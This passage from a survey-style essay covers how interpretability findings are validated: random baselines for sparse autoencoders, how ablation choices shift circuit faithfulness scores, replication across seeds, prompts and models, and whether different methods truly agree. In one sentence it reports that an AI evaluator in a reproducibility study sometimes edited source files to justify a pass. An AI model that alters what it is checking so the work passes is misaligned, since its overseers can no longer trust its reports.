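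Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders fail on trained models, and there is evidence that they don't always fail. Adam Karvonen and colleagues had found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful concepts in chess need not be rare in the way words are, so the input accounts for less of the structure that autoencoders find. According to a forum comment on *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Karvonen and other interpretability researchers responded that Heap and colleagues' results are valid but partly due to the particular scoring pipeline.

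In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds to the rebuilt activation. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from a random start. On Gemma 2 2B, these partly randomised baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a labelled concept (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing one fact while leaving related facts alone (0.73 against 0.72).

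These near ties are less damning than they first appear, because the limit on movement still allowed a good deal of learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it could do that and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to the start. When the decoder was frozen, the share of variation that the autoencoder could rebuild dropped from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score dropped from about 0.73 to about 0.6, so learned directions do matter for both measures. But an editing score of 0.6 is still high for random directions, and anyone who saw that score alone might take it as evidence of real features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict against autoencoders.

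A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), again found high interpretability scores on a randomly initialised GPT-2, but that model's features did not recur when the autoencoder was retrained from a different random start.

Passing a random-network control is evidence that training produced the result, but the network may still not use what the method found. For example, the finding that number is readable at the noun in BERT's late layers could easily pass, although the model has apparently stopped using it by then. The control also suits circuits less well, because a random network usually has no behaviour for a circuit to explain. It is more natural to compare a circuit with random circuits in the trained network. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a software agent to search for circuits, checks whether a random set of connections of the same size fails to reproduce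 the behaviour. This check requires a way to score circuits, and the usual score is faithfulness.

### How to calculate faithfulness

A common version of faithfulness uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Yao and colleagues' agreement gap is an average difference between two logits. The researcher keeps the circuit, replaces the activations of everything else, and calculates

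faithfulness = 100 × (logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (logit difference of the full model)

A score of 100% means that the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and a negative score means that it favours the wrong one. The formula doesn't specify what replaces the activations outside the circuit. They can be replaced with zeros (zero ablation), an average (mean ablation) or the activations from another input, often one with a different right answer (resample ablation).

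An invented network with three parts shows how much this can matter. Heads A and B each output +1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. A third part, the gate G, outputs 1 on every sentence, perhaps because it registers that a verb comes next. The logit difference in favour of "are" is

G × (2A + 3B)

On "The keys to the cabinet" the full network gives 1 × (2 + 3) = 5. The comparison is between two circuits of equal size, one that keeps A and G and one that keeps A and B. Resampling takes replacement values from "The key to the cabinet", where B is −1 and G is still 1. The mean is taken over sentences that are half singular and half plural, so B averages 0 and G averages 1.

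| Replacement | Circuit of A and G | Circuit of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 × (2 + 0) = 2, or 40% | 0 × (2 + 3) = 0, or 0% |
| Mean | 1 × (2 + 0) = 2, or 40% | 1 × (2 + 3) = 5, or 100% |
| Resample | 1 × (2 − 3) = −1, or −20% | 1 × (2 + 3) = 5, or 100% |

Zero ablation ranks A and G first, and resampling ranks A and B first. The results are not noisy, and testing more sentences would not change the table. Resampling misses the gate because the gate's value is 1 in every sentence, so swapping in the value from another sentence changes nothing. Zero ablation reveals the gate, but only by putting the network into a state that no sentence produces. There is good reason to choose A and B to explain how the network tells plural from singular, but that circuit leaves out an essential part if the aim is to identify everything the network needs in order to favour a verb.

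### An early warning about the scores

This problem turned up in the field's best-known circuit, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right answer is "Mary". In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the procedures in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then re-tested the circuit.

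Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 87%, using mean ablation on whole parts at particular positions in the sentence. Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they ablated individual connections between parts instead, and lower scores when they ablated at every position. Resampling also tended to lower the scores. Some combinations of these methods gave scores above 100%, which can happen when an ablation removes parts that oppose the right answer, and others gave scores below zero. Miller and colleagues argue that with a different procedure, Wang and colleagues might have chosen a different circuit and therefore given a different account of how GPT-2 does the task.

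The faithfulness score also depended on whether the results were averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first and then dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores. Scores for single sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit that looked faithful on average failed to match the model on many individual sentences.

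Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny network compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only information about word positions, which is the same for every input, like the output of the gate G. The connection belongs in the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on this network because researchers had graded them against the zero-ablation answer, while the methods used resampling. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the resampling answer, all three scored perfectly.

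### When the worse circuit scores higher

An unstable score might still be good enough for choosing between circuits, if better circuits usually came out ahead. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. Their main faithfulness score uses the whole distribution of predictions instead of two logits:

F = −(average over inputs of the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's)

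The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical, so a higher F is better. They then measured each circuit's behaviour, Q, on 100 new prompts. For most tasks, Q is the percentage of cases in which the circuit, with everything outside it resampled, gives the same answer as the full model. A pair is misranked when the circuit with the lower Q has the higher F.

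Geng and colleagues began with published circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models and made same-size variants by swapping some parts for others. One task was Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 has to complete a span of years with an end year later than the start year. Under resampling, F misranked 4.4% of the pairs of variants for this task, and the worse circuit in those pairs was behind by only 1.2 percentage points on average. With zeros as the replacement, F misranked 53.4% of the pairs, more than the 50% expected from choosing at random, and the average gap was 25.5 points.

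Geng and colleagues then ran each of four automatic circuit-finding methods 30 times per task and compared only circuits found by the same method. ACDC removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output. EAP estimates the effect of each connection from the output's sensitivity to it, and EAP-IG refines the estimate by measuring sensitivity at several points between two inputs. Edge-SP uses optimisation to select which connections to keep. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs in the four pretrained-model tasks and, in brackets, the average loss in Q in percentage points.

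| Method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Under resampling, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, but it was usually worse by only a point or two. We should expect some disagreement of this size even from a good score, because F depends on every probability while Q depends mostly on the final answer, which a tiny shift in probability can change when two options are nearly level. The large losses under zero ablation are harder to explain this way.

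However, Geng and colleagues always measure Q under resampling, so it isn't a neutral way to compare the replacements. In the invented network, the circuit of A and G gives the wrong verb under resampling and so has the lower Q. Zero ablation ranks this circuit higher, which they would count as a misranking, although a researcher who thinks the gate is essential could blame resampling instead. Part of the rise from 4.4% to 53.4% may therefore reflect disagreement between the two replacements. InterpBench, a set of small models with known mechanisms, provides some independent reason to trust Q, because the known circuits score at least 97% on Q. But Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match a model's answers without being its mechanism.

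They argue that the misrankings occur because replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, which disrupts some circuits more than others. To test this, they took 100 pairs that F had misranked on two separate sets of prompts and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that put the better circuit ahead on both sets. In 60, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, so the 96% does not measure how much of all misranking has this cause, but it does show that the ranking can depend on signals that neither circuit includes. Of the 50 pairs misranked under resampling, 49 were reversible. Taking replacement values from real sentences therefore does not solve the problem, since an activation that is ordinary in its own sentence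 may be abnormal in another.

Changing the metric doesn't solve the problem either. Geng and colleagues also scored the automatically discovered circuits by logit difference and by difference in probability. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons on the pretrained models, all three scores were higher for the worse circuit. All three are calculated from the same altered runs, so their agreement may reflect an effect of the alteration.

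A faithfulness score can be exact without being a definite result about the circuit. The 87% for Wang and colleagues' circuit was measured with average activations fed into GPT-2 at certain positions, and GPT-2 never runs that way in ordinary use. If a circuit scores higher than its rivals under zero, mean and resample ablation, the choice of replacement activations matters less. If the ranking reverses between methods, more prompts and greater precision won't settle which circuit is better, and researchers have to decide whether the parts that do the same thing on every input belong to the behaviour they want to explain.

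## Replication

A biologist who repeats another laboratory's experiment inevitably changes something. The philosopher John Norton's *Replicability of Experiment* gives an example. In 1984 the editors of the *Lancet* wanted to publish Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's evidence linking a bacterium to stomach ulcers, but could not find a reviewer who believed it. A colleague named Skirrow had his own laboratory repeat the work, got similar results and told the journal, which soon published the paper. His replication ruled out contamination in Marshall and Warren's laboratory as the explanation for the finding.

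A rerun of an experiment on a neural network can be identical to the original except for tiny rounding differences between machines. Norton points out that an exact repetition tests only whether a random slip in carrying out the experiment produced the result. Ruling out a problem with the materials or the operator requires changing them. Researchers who want to replicate a finding about a network therefore have to choose what to vary. Their options can be roughly ordered from the smallest departure from the original experiment to the largest.

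| What changes | What a failure usually means |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same code and data) | The code or its description is incomplete. The finding may still be right. |
| The implementation | The result depends on a bug or on a choice that nobody reported. |
| The prompts | If the new prompts are of the same kind, the finding may have been noise. If they are of a different kind, its scope is narrower. |
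| The method's random seed | The method could equally have picked out other parts or features. |
| The network, retrained from a new random start | The finding belongs to one set of weights. |
| The model | The finding does not extend to that model. |
| The team | The first team's unrecorded judgement shaped the result, or the second team made a mistake. |

How much a failed replication matters also depends on what the original researchers claimed. If no attention head in Meta's Llama models carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural, that is a counterexample to the claim that language models in general have such a head, but it doesn't count against the claim that a certain head in GPT-2 does this.

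### The same code, and new code

Even rerunning the original code often goes wrong. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 interpretability projects, of which 20 were produced by AI agents and ten were repositories that human researchers had released with their papers. An AI evaluator ran the code, tried to reproduce the results without seeing the final report, and filled in a checklist. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure.

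This doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were wrong. A block of code counted as a failure if it crashed or duplicated another block, and a project passed an item only if it passed in all three evaluation runs. Some failures were more serious. One agent had studied how GPT-2 predicts acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit's output and the model's, but the evaluator got 0.72 every time. The agent had used only the first 20 examples and had not said so, which meant that a reader of the report could not have known what the 0.66 measured, even though the new figure was better for the circuit. Among the human repositories, one lacked the code for its probes and robustness tests, and another contained a notebook that would not open. These faults in the record don't settle whether the findings are true.

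The evaluator caught 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, and another 51 that they missed. The reviewers were three of the study's own authors, one per project, so this is a limited check. In early runs the evaluator sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass.

A team that writes its own code has to settle details that the first team may not have reported, and those choices can change the result. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in a small Llama model with seven variants of the EAP search method. On the Greater-Than task, one variant found a circuit of 10 connections and another found a circuit of 28. Either circuit would have seemed credible by itself, because each gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts, but the two shared only three connections.

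Agreeing on a standard metric would help only modestly. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes a preregistered sweep through defensible choices of analysis. The choice of metric mattered more than any other, but fixing it removed less than a fifth of the measured instability. One of seven search objectives in a public software library also failed to run on the library's own standard task.

### New prompts

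Méloux and colleagues also tested how much circuits depend on the sample of prompts. They drew 100 new samples from the original prompts with replacement, a procedure called bootstrapping, which repeats some prompts and leaves out others. They searched for a circuit in each sample and measured how far two circuits overlap with the Jaccard index:

J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in at least one of them)

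Under bootstrap resampling, J averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. At that score, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. J rose to 0.79 with new prompts generated from the same template and to 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. Resampling the old prompts changed the circuit more than generating new ones did, but a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, so the search has less variety to average over. The paraphrasing average leaves out subject–verb agreement, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

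Circuits vary because the effect of a connection varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often about half its mean, and for EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean. The search averages these scores and applies a cut-off, so a small change in the sample can add or remove a borderline connection. Some of the disagreement may therefore concern borderline connections around a stable core. The Jaccard index can't show whether this is so, because it counts every connection equally. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the index averages above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

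One response is to keep only the parts of a circuit that survive changes to the examples. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) proposes deleting each example with probability p, running an existing search method on the rest, and repeating this 1,000 times. A part enters the circuit only if more than a fraction τ of the searches select it.

This gives a guarantee, which holds with 99.9% confidence. Suppose someone changes r of the examples. The changes can affect a search only if at least one changed example escapes deletion, which has probability 1 − pʳ. A part's selection rate can fall by no more than this, so a part that starts above τ remains above one half as long as

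r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues mostly used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives a limit of 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to only one example. Deleting 99% of the examples each time would raise the limit to 59, but the set of examples would have to be very large to leave enough for the search.

In GPT-2, the certified circuits matched the perfect accuracy of ordinary circuits on three tasks while using 38% to 75% fewer connections, which suggests that many of the unstable connections were unnecessary. The results for images are harder to interpret. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit biased towards "crocodile" for any input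 would do well on crocodiles. The circuits were also not reproducing the network's behaviour on the pictures that they got right and the network got wrong.

Repeating an experiment with different kinds of prompts tests how far a claim extends. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote variants of four tasks that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. They checked whether a circuit from one variant was about as faithful on another variant as that variant's own circuit. Across 136 pairs in three models, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. One task lists which object is in which box and asks what one of the boxes contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and only 0.27 on questions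 about the eighth.

Failures like this limit a claim's scope without refuting it. The first-object circuit still works on the prompts that produced it, but it would be a mistake to call it the circuit for the whole task. Rai and colleagues also counted any drop larger than sampling noise as a failure, so the counts include modest shortfalls. Pairs that transferred in both directions had a median Jaccard index of only 0.54, almost the same as pairs that transferred in one direction. Two circuits can therefore overlap this little and still work on each other's prompts, so the low overlaps in the bootstrap experiment don't refute a circuit by themselves.

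Success on new prompts can mislead too. Rai and colleagues mixed the box task with arithmetic and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes. Nearly all the combined circuit's connections came from the circuits found for each task separately. A researcher who tested the combined circuit on new prompts from the same mixture would probably replicate the result, and could wrongly conclude that the model uses a single mechanism for both tasks.

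### New seeds for autoencoders

A seed determines the random numbers from which a sparse autoencoder starts training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched the features of each pair of autoencoders and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its counterpart. 42% of features were shared between autoencoders with about 32,000 features on Pythia-160m, and 30% between those with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on Pythia-160m, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others.

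Some of the unmatched features were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the second autoencoder had no close equivalent. The amount of overlap also depends on the autoencoder's design. Earlier studies had reported more than 90% overlap for smaller autoencoders of another type, and Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that type. They also learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection. Other researchers had matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection, and the shared seed may partly explain their success.

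Gerasimov and colleagues, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, under a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose used. Few features were near this average, because many reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

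The unstable features did not recur individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run. Similarly, two surveyors can map the same field with grids set at different angles, and none of their lines will coincide. A feature's failure to recur is therefore evidence against the claim that it is one of the model's own units, but the model may still represent something in that region.

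### Other networks, and closed ones

Researchers who retrain a network from a new random start cannot look for "head 5" again, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. They have to describe what the head does and then search for any part that does it. A function can move even during one training run, as carrying grammatical number did in Pythia-1b.

The same applies to a different model. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designs and runs interpretability experiments. In Pythia-1b, the system identified an attention head that matters for reporting what another person believes. Zeroing the head lowered accuracy on questions about beliefs from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on questions about the facts remained at 0.71. The system found similar heads in Pythia-2.8B and in OLMo, another family of open models. This is evidence that more than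 one network learns this kind of head, at least among fairly small open models.

The confusions about belief that prompted this work also occurred in GPT, Gemini and Claude. But tracing how the heads developed required copies of a model from throughout its training, so the system worked on Pythia and OLMo, whose developers release such copies. With closed models, outsiders can usually send prompts but can't read or alter the activations, so they can't rerun the original experiment. For example, Anthropic found that one of its Claude models plans rhymes in advance, but outsiders trying to repeat the finding have had to use other models. If an attempt fails, the company can reply that its own model is different, which may well be true. But a claim gains no support from surviving tests that could not have refuted it. A company can test its claim better by asking a second internal team to repeat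 the experiment with new code, or by giving outside researchers supervised access.

### Who does the replicating

Researchers have had little incentive to repeat one another's work, because such papers are hard to publish. The *Call for Papers* (2026) for BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, announced a special track for reproducing established results. It asked for random baselines, effect sizes, and tests on new models and datasets. An accompanying challenge invited participants to strengthen a paper's baselines, find out which components of a method matter, try the method in new settings, or change how its results are measured, and it welcomed negative results. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, also announced an official track for such work.

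AI systems could make replication much easier. Wang, Fang and colleagues gave Mechanist and two other systems a claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers. Each system had to design its own test of the claim without access to the paper or its code. Human experts scored the use of data, the design, the execution and the analysis. Mechanist scored between 83% and 92% on each, ahead of Claude Code, a general coding agent, and well ahead of AI Scientist, a system built for autonomous research.

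These scores measure how well the systems ran the tests, not how many of the 16 claims held up. A badly run test is weak evidence about a claim, even when the claim fails it. Many of AI Scientist's runs used up their budget on missing software and unfamiliar file layouts. In one steering experiment, Claude Code used a different method from the one required, so a negative result might have come from that change. Physicists faced a similar question when Dayton Miller failed to reproduce a result that supported relativity. Norton explains that they kept the theory because they became convinced that Miller had not eliminated disturbances from his experiment.

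### Repeating a shared mistake

The most serious objection to relying on replication is that independent teams can all make the same mistake. Norton discusses trials in which patients seemed to benefit from other people's prayers. Successful repetitions did not persuade sceptics, who doubted that prayer could produce the effect. Repetition can rule out particular disturbances, but it can't show that the experiment could reveal what the researchers were looking for.

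In Méloux and colleagues' results on subject–verb agreement, four of the seven search variants found very similar circuits, with a Jaccard index of at least 0.8 between the most typical circuit and each of the other three. But all seven circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about three quarters of the prompts. The certification procedure can also fail when results are consistent, because it will certify a wrong connection if the search method selects it in every sample.

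AI replicators may share more assumptions than human teams do. Mechanist draws on a library of 32 standard methods and a database of about 13,000 studies, so its tests are likely to follow the field's habits even when it has not seen the paper it is testing.

Each change in a replication rules out one possible explanation of the result, but researchers also need to check what all the replications had in common. For example, patching between singular and plural sentences misses parts of the network that do the same thing for both, and repeating this with more prompts, seeds and models won't reveal them. Finding them requires a method that doesn't depend on that contrast.

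## Agreement with other methods

Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin listed thirteen independent ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. They all gave about the same value, which would be a remarkable coincidence if atoms did not exist. Philosophers call such a result robust. Any method can produce artefacts, but methods that have little in common are unlikely to produce the same one. The word "robust" originally described theoretical models whose conclusions hold when their assumptions change, and the philosopher William Wimsatt helped to generalise the idea in a 1981 essay.

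The argument therefore depends less on how many methods agree than on whether they would go wrong for different reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, methods can be independent because they use different physical processes, as a light microscope and an electron microscope do, or because researchers interpret their data with different theoretical assumptions. In biology, methods that differ in one of these ways usually differ in the other. This is often not true in interpretability, where two methods that do quite different things to a network can rest on the same assumption.

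### The mesosome

Between about 1960 and 1983, many biologists believed that bacteria contain a membrane-bound structure called the mesosome, comparable to the nucleus or mitochondria of larger cells. They could see it only with an electron microscope, because a light microscope can't show the inside of something as small as a bacterium. Some researchers embedded the cells and cut them into thin slices, while others froze them quickly and broke them open along their membranes. At first mesosomes appeared under a variety of conditions, which looked like agreement between methods. Then more and more researchers failed to find them, and experiments showed that the chemicals used to fix the cells damaged membranes directly. By the mid-1980s biologists had concluded that mesosomes were artefacts.

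Slicing and freezing are very different procedures, but the difference is no protection if the cells have already been through the same fixative.

Historians and philosophers still disagree about what settled the dispute over mesosomes. Nicolas Rasmussen offered a largely sociological explanation in 1993, which drew wide criticism. Sylvia Culp argued in 1994 that biologists had followed whichever body of evidence was more robust, accepting mesosomes at first and rejecting them later. But her account needs a way to compare the robustness of conflicting bodies of evidence, and nobody has come up with one. Robert Hudson replied in 1999 that robustness played no part, and that biologists who relied on it would never have believed in mesosomes. In his view, biologists trusted the pictures while they had reason to think the preparation reliable, and stopped when experiments showed that it wasn't.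 Marcel Weber, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks biologists needed only an ordinary causal experiment, which showed that the fixative produced the mesosomes.

Hudson and Weber are more convincing about how the dispute ended. But disagreement between pictures mattered too, because biologists became suspicious when some of their pictures no longer showed mesosomes. They then used experiments on the fixative to decide which pictures to believe. They also never managed to isolate mesosomes from broken cells, although they had isolated mitochondria that way.

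Interpretability researchers can vary the intervention, their equivalent of a fixative, and check whether the result changes. Geng and colleagues changed the replacement activations and found that the ranking of circuits changed too.

### How much a second method adds

Some arithmetic shows how much a shared fault matters. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a certain attention head causes a behaviour. Two methods are available. Each gives a positive result 80% of the time if the head is a cause and 20% of the time if it isn't. After one positive result, Bayes's theorem gives

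0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63

If the methods err independently, two positive results give

0.3 × 0.8² / (0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.2²) = 0.192 / 0.220 = 0.87

Now suppose that half of each method's false alarms come from a fault that affects both, such as replacement activations that disrupt the network. When the head is not a cause, this fault sets off both methods 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, each method must give a false alarm one time in nine to keep its overall rate at 20%. Both methods are then wrong together with probability

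0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 0.111

If the claim is false, the probability that both methods still support it is 0.111, nearly three times the 0.04 that independent errors would give. With this rate, the probability that the claim is true after two positive results is 0.192 / (0.192 + 0.7 × 0.111), or 0.71.

| Results | Independent errors | Half the false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|
| One method used, positive | 0.63 | 0.63 |
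| Both positive | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| One positive, one negative | 0.30 | 0.44 |

A second positive result raises the probability by 24 points if the two methods' errors are independent, but by only 8 if the methods share the fault. Disagreement also counts for less when faults are shared. If independent methods disagree, the probability returns to 0.3. Methods with a shared fault often give the same false positive, so a positive result from only one of them is less likely to be false.

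If the shared fault caused more than about four fifths of the false alarms, a second positive would lower the probability. It would be more likely after a false first positive than after a true one, which would be followed by another only 80% of the time. This assumes that the methods still detect real causes independently, which is unlikely when they have so much else in common. If they always gave the same result, a second positive would leave the probability at 0.63.

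Researchers rarely know these rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection to Bayesian accounts of biology, where scientists can only guess how probable a result would be if a given mechanism were at work. The calculation is still useful because it leads researchers to consider what could make both methods wrong at once.

### What interpretability methods share

Most interpretability methods read the same activations, and many intervene in the same way. Attribution patching, for example, estimates the results of activation patching, so agreement between the two mainly shows that the estimate is good. Bechtel called this kind of agreement calibration.

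Some methods agree because the mathematics guarantees it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several pairs of attribution methods that look distinct but are equivalent under certain conditions. For example, one version of DeepLIFT gives the same answer as Integrated Gradients in the limit of small changes to the input. A researcher who ran both in that limit would learn no more about the network than by running one of them.

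Two methods can share an assumption that is hard to notice because their operations are so different. A probe reads a direction from the activations, while steering adds one. But researchers who treat a match between them as evidence about a concept usually assume that the network represents concepts as directions, and that moving further along a direction means more of the same concept. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges this assumption. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths, and two vectors that each steer well for one task but steer for an unrelated third task when added together. These results show that a direction can have a reliable effect at one strength without standing for one concept at every strength. Hewitt deliberately trained the vectors to behave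 this way, so they aren't evidence that ordinary steering vectors are as erratic.

Agreement between methods is also no help if none of them responds to the property in question. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up all suggest that they are identical, and only a magnet reveals the difference.

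One remedy is to compare methods that differ more, such as an intervention on activations and one on the input or the network's weights. But these methods may measure different things, in which case whether they agree is not a reliable test of either result.

### Answers to different questions

In *Persistent Evidential Discordance*, Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024) use Jacob Stegenga's distinction between inconsistent and incongruous evidence. Evidence is inconsistent when similar studies contradict each other. For example, in 1996 the psychologist John Bargh and colleagues reported that people walked away more slowly after making sentences out of words associated with old age. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect, and suggested that it appeared only when the experimenters knew which group a participant was in. Evidence is incongruous when different kinds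 of study produce results so different that nobody can tell whether they conflict without further assumptions.

Many disagreements between interpretability methods are incongruous in this way. For each family of methods, Joshi and colleagues compare the question researchers typically use it to answer with the quantity it actually estimates.

| Methods | What researchers often want to know | What the methods estimate |
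|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which parts of the input were responsible for the output? | How sensitive the output is near one input, or how much each part contributes relative to a chosen baseline |
| Probes | Does the network represent this concept? | Whether a simple classifier can separate examples with the concept from examples without it |
| Patching and circuit analysis | Which parts uniquely produce the behaviour? | The effect of one kind of replacement on the output, over the prompts tested |
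| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | What are the network's basic units? | The factors that best satisfy the method's training objective |

A probe and an ablation can therefore produce opposite results and both be right. Joshi and colleagues cite Yanai Elazar and others, who found that a probe's accuracy at reading a property does not correlate with how much the model's performance depends on that property. Probes and patching have also given conflicting evidence about whether models plan their rhymes.

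Even methods from one family can measure different things. Sarpong and Commey describe a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which method is correct is usually the wrong question, because each uses a different definition of importance.

An invented model with two thermometer readings as inputs, x₁ and x₂, shows how this happens. The model's output is x₁. The thermometers always agree, their average reading is 0, and today both read 1. A method based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory, reveals the readings one at a time and averages what each adds to the output over both possible orders. One version sets any unrevealed reading to its average. Revealing x₂ then never changes the output, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. Another version uses the expected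 output given the revealed readings. Revealing that x₂ is 1 also reveals that x₁ is 1, so whichever reading comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each scores 0.5.

The scores of 1 and 0 describe how the model's output would change if someone changed a reading. The equal scores describe how much an observer can learn about the output from each reading. Both calculations are correct, and more data would not make them agree. But someone who wants to know what causes the output should use the scores of 1 and 0, because changing x₂ alone does not affect it.

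Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros argue that when similar studies keep contradicting each other, the usual reason is a systematic bias, so repeating the same experiments rarely helps. They recommend tracing each result back through the choices that turned raw measurements into a claim. For a network, this means comparing the prompts, the replacement activations, the metric and the wording of the conclusion. If two groups ablate the same head using the same prompts and replacement activations, and one reports a 70% drop while the other reports 5%, someone has made a mistake. If one group patched the head and the other trained a probe on it, their results may not conflict, because the two methods measure different things.

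### Locating a fact and editing it

The best-known disagreement of this kind is about where language models store facts. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of patching called causal tracing to find where a model recalls that, for example, the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They scrambled the model's representation of "Eiffel Tower", then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which restorations made the model answer "Paris" again. The results pointed to MLPs in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues then altered the weights of one such MLP so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The success of these edits seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stored the fact.

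In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether edits worked better in the layers that tracing had picked out. They found that tracing results were almost useless for predicting where an edit would succeed, and that edits often worked well in other layers. A successful edit was therefore weak evidence about where the fact was stored, because it would probably have succeeded even if the fact were stored elsewhere. In the calculation above, this means the second method had a high rate of false alarms.

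This doesn't show that tracing gives wrong answers. Tracing replaces activations and measures whether the original answer returns, whereas editing changes weights and measures whether a new answer appears. The original answer may come from one place in the network even if edits at many places can change it.

Later work makes it look less likely that a model stores a fact in a single place. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and models recalled facts through several paths. If that is right, tracing may find one important path while an edit works through another.

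Edits can also change a model's answers without changing the knowledge stored in it. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that edits can revert when someone rephrases the prompt, and that several edits don't combine reliably. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget hazardous information, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the information instead of removing it. A developer who checked only the model's answers would have concluded that the information was gone.

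### Neurons or learned features

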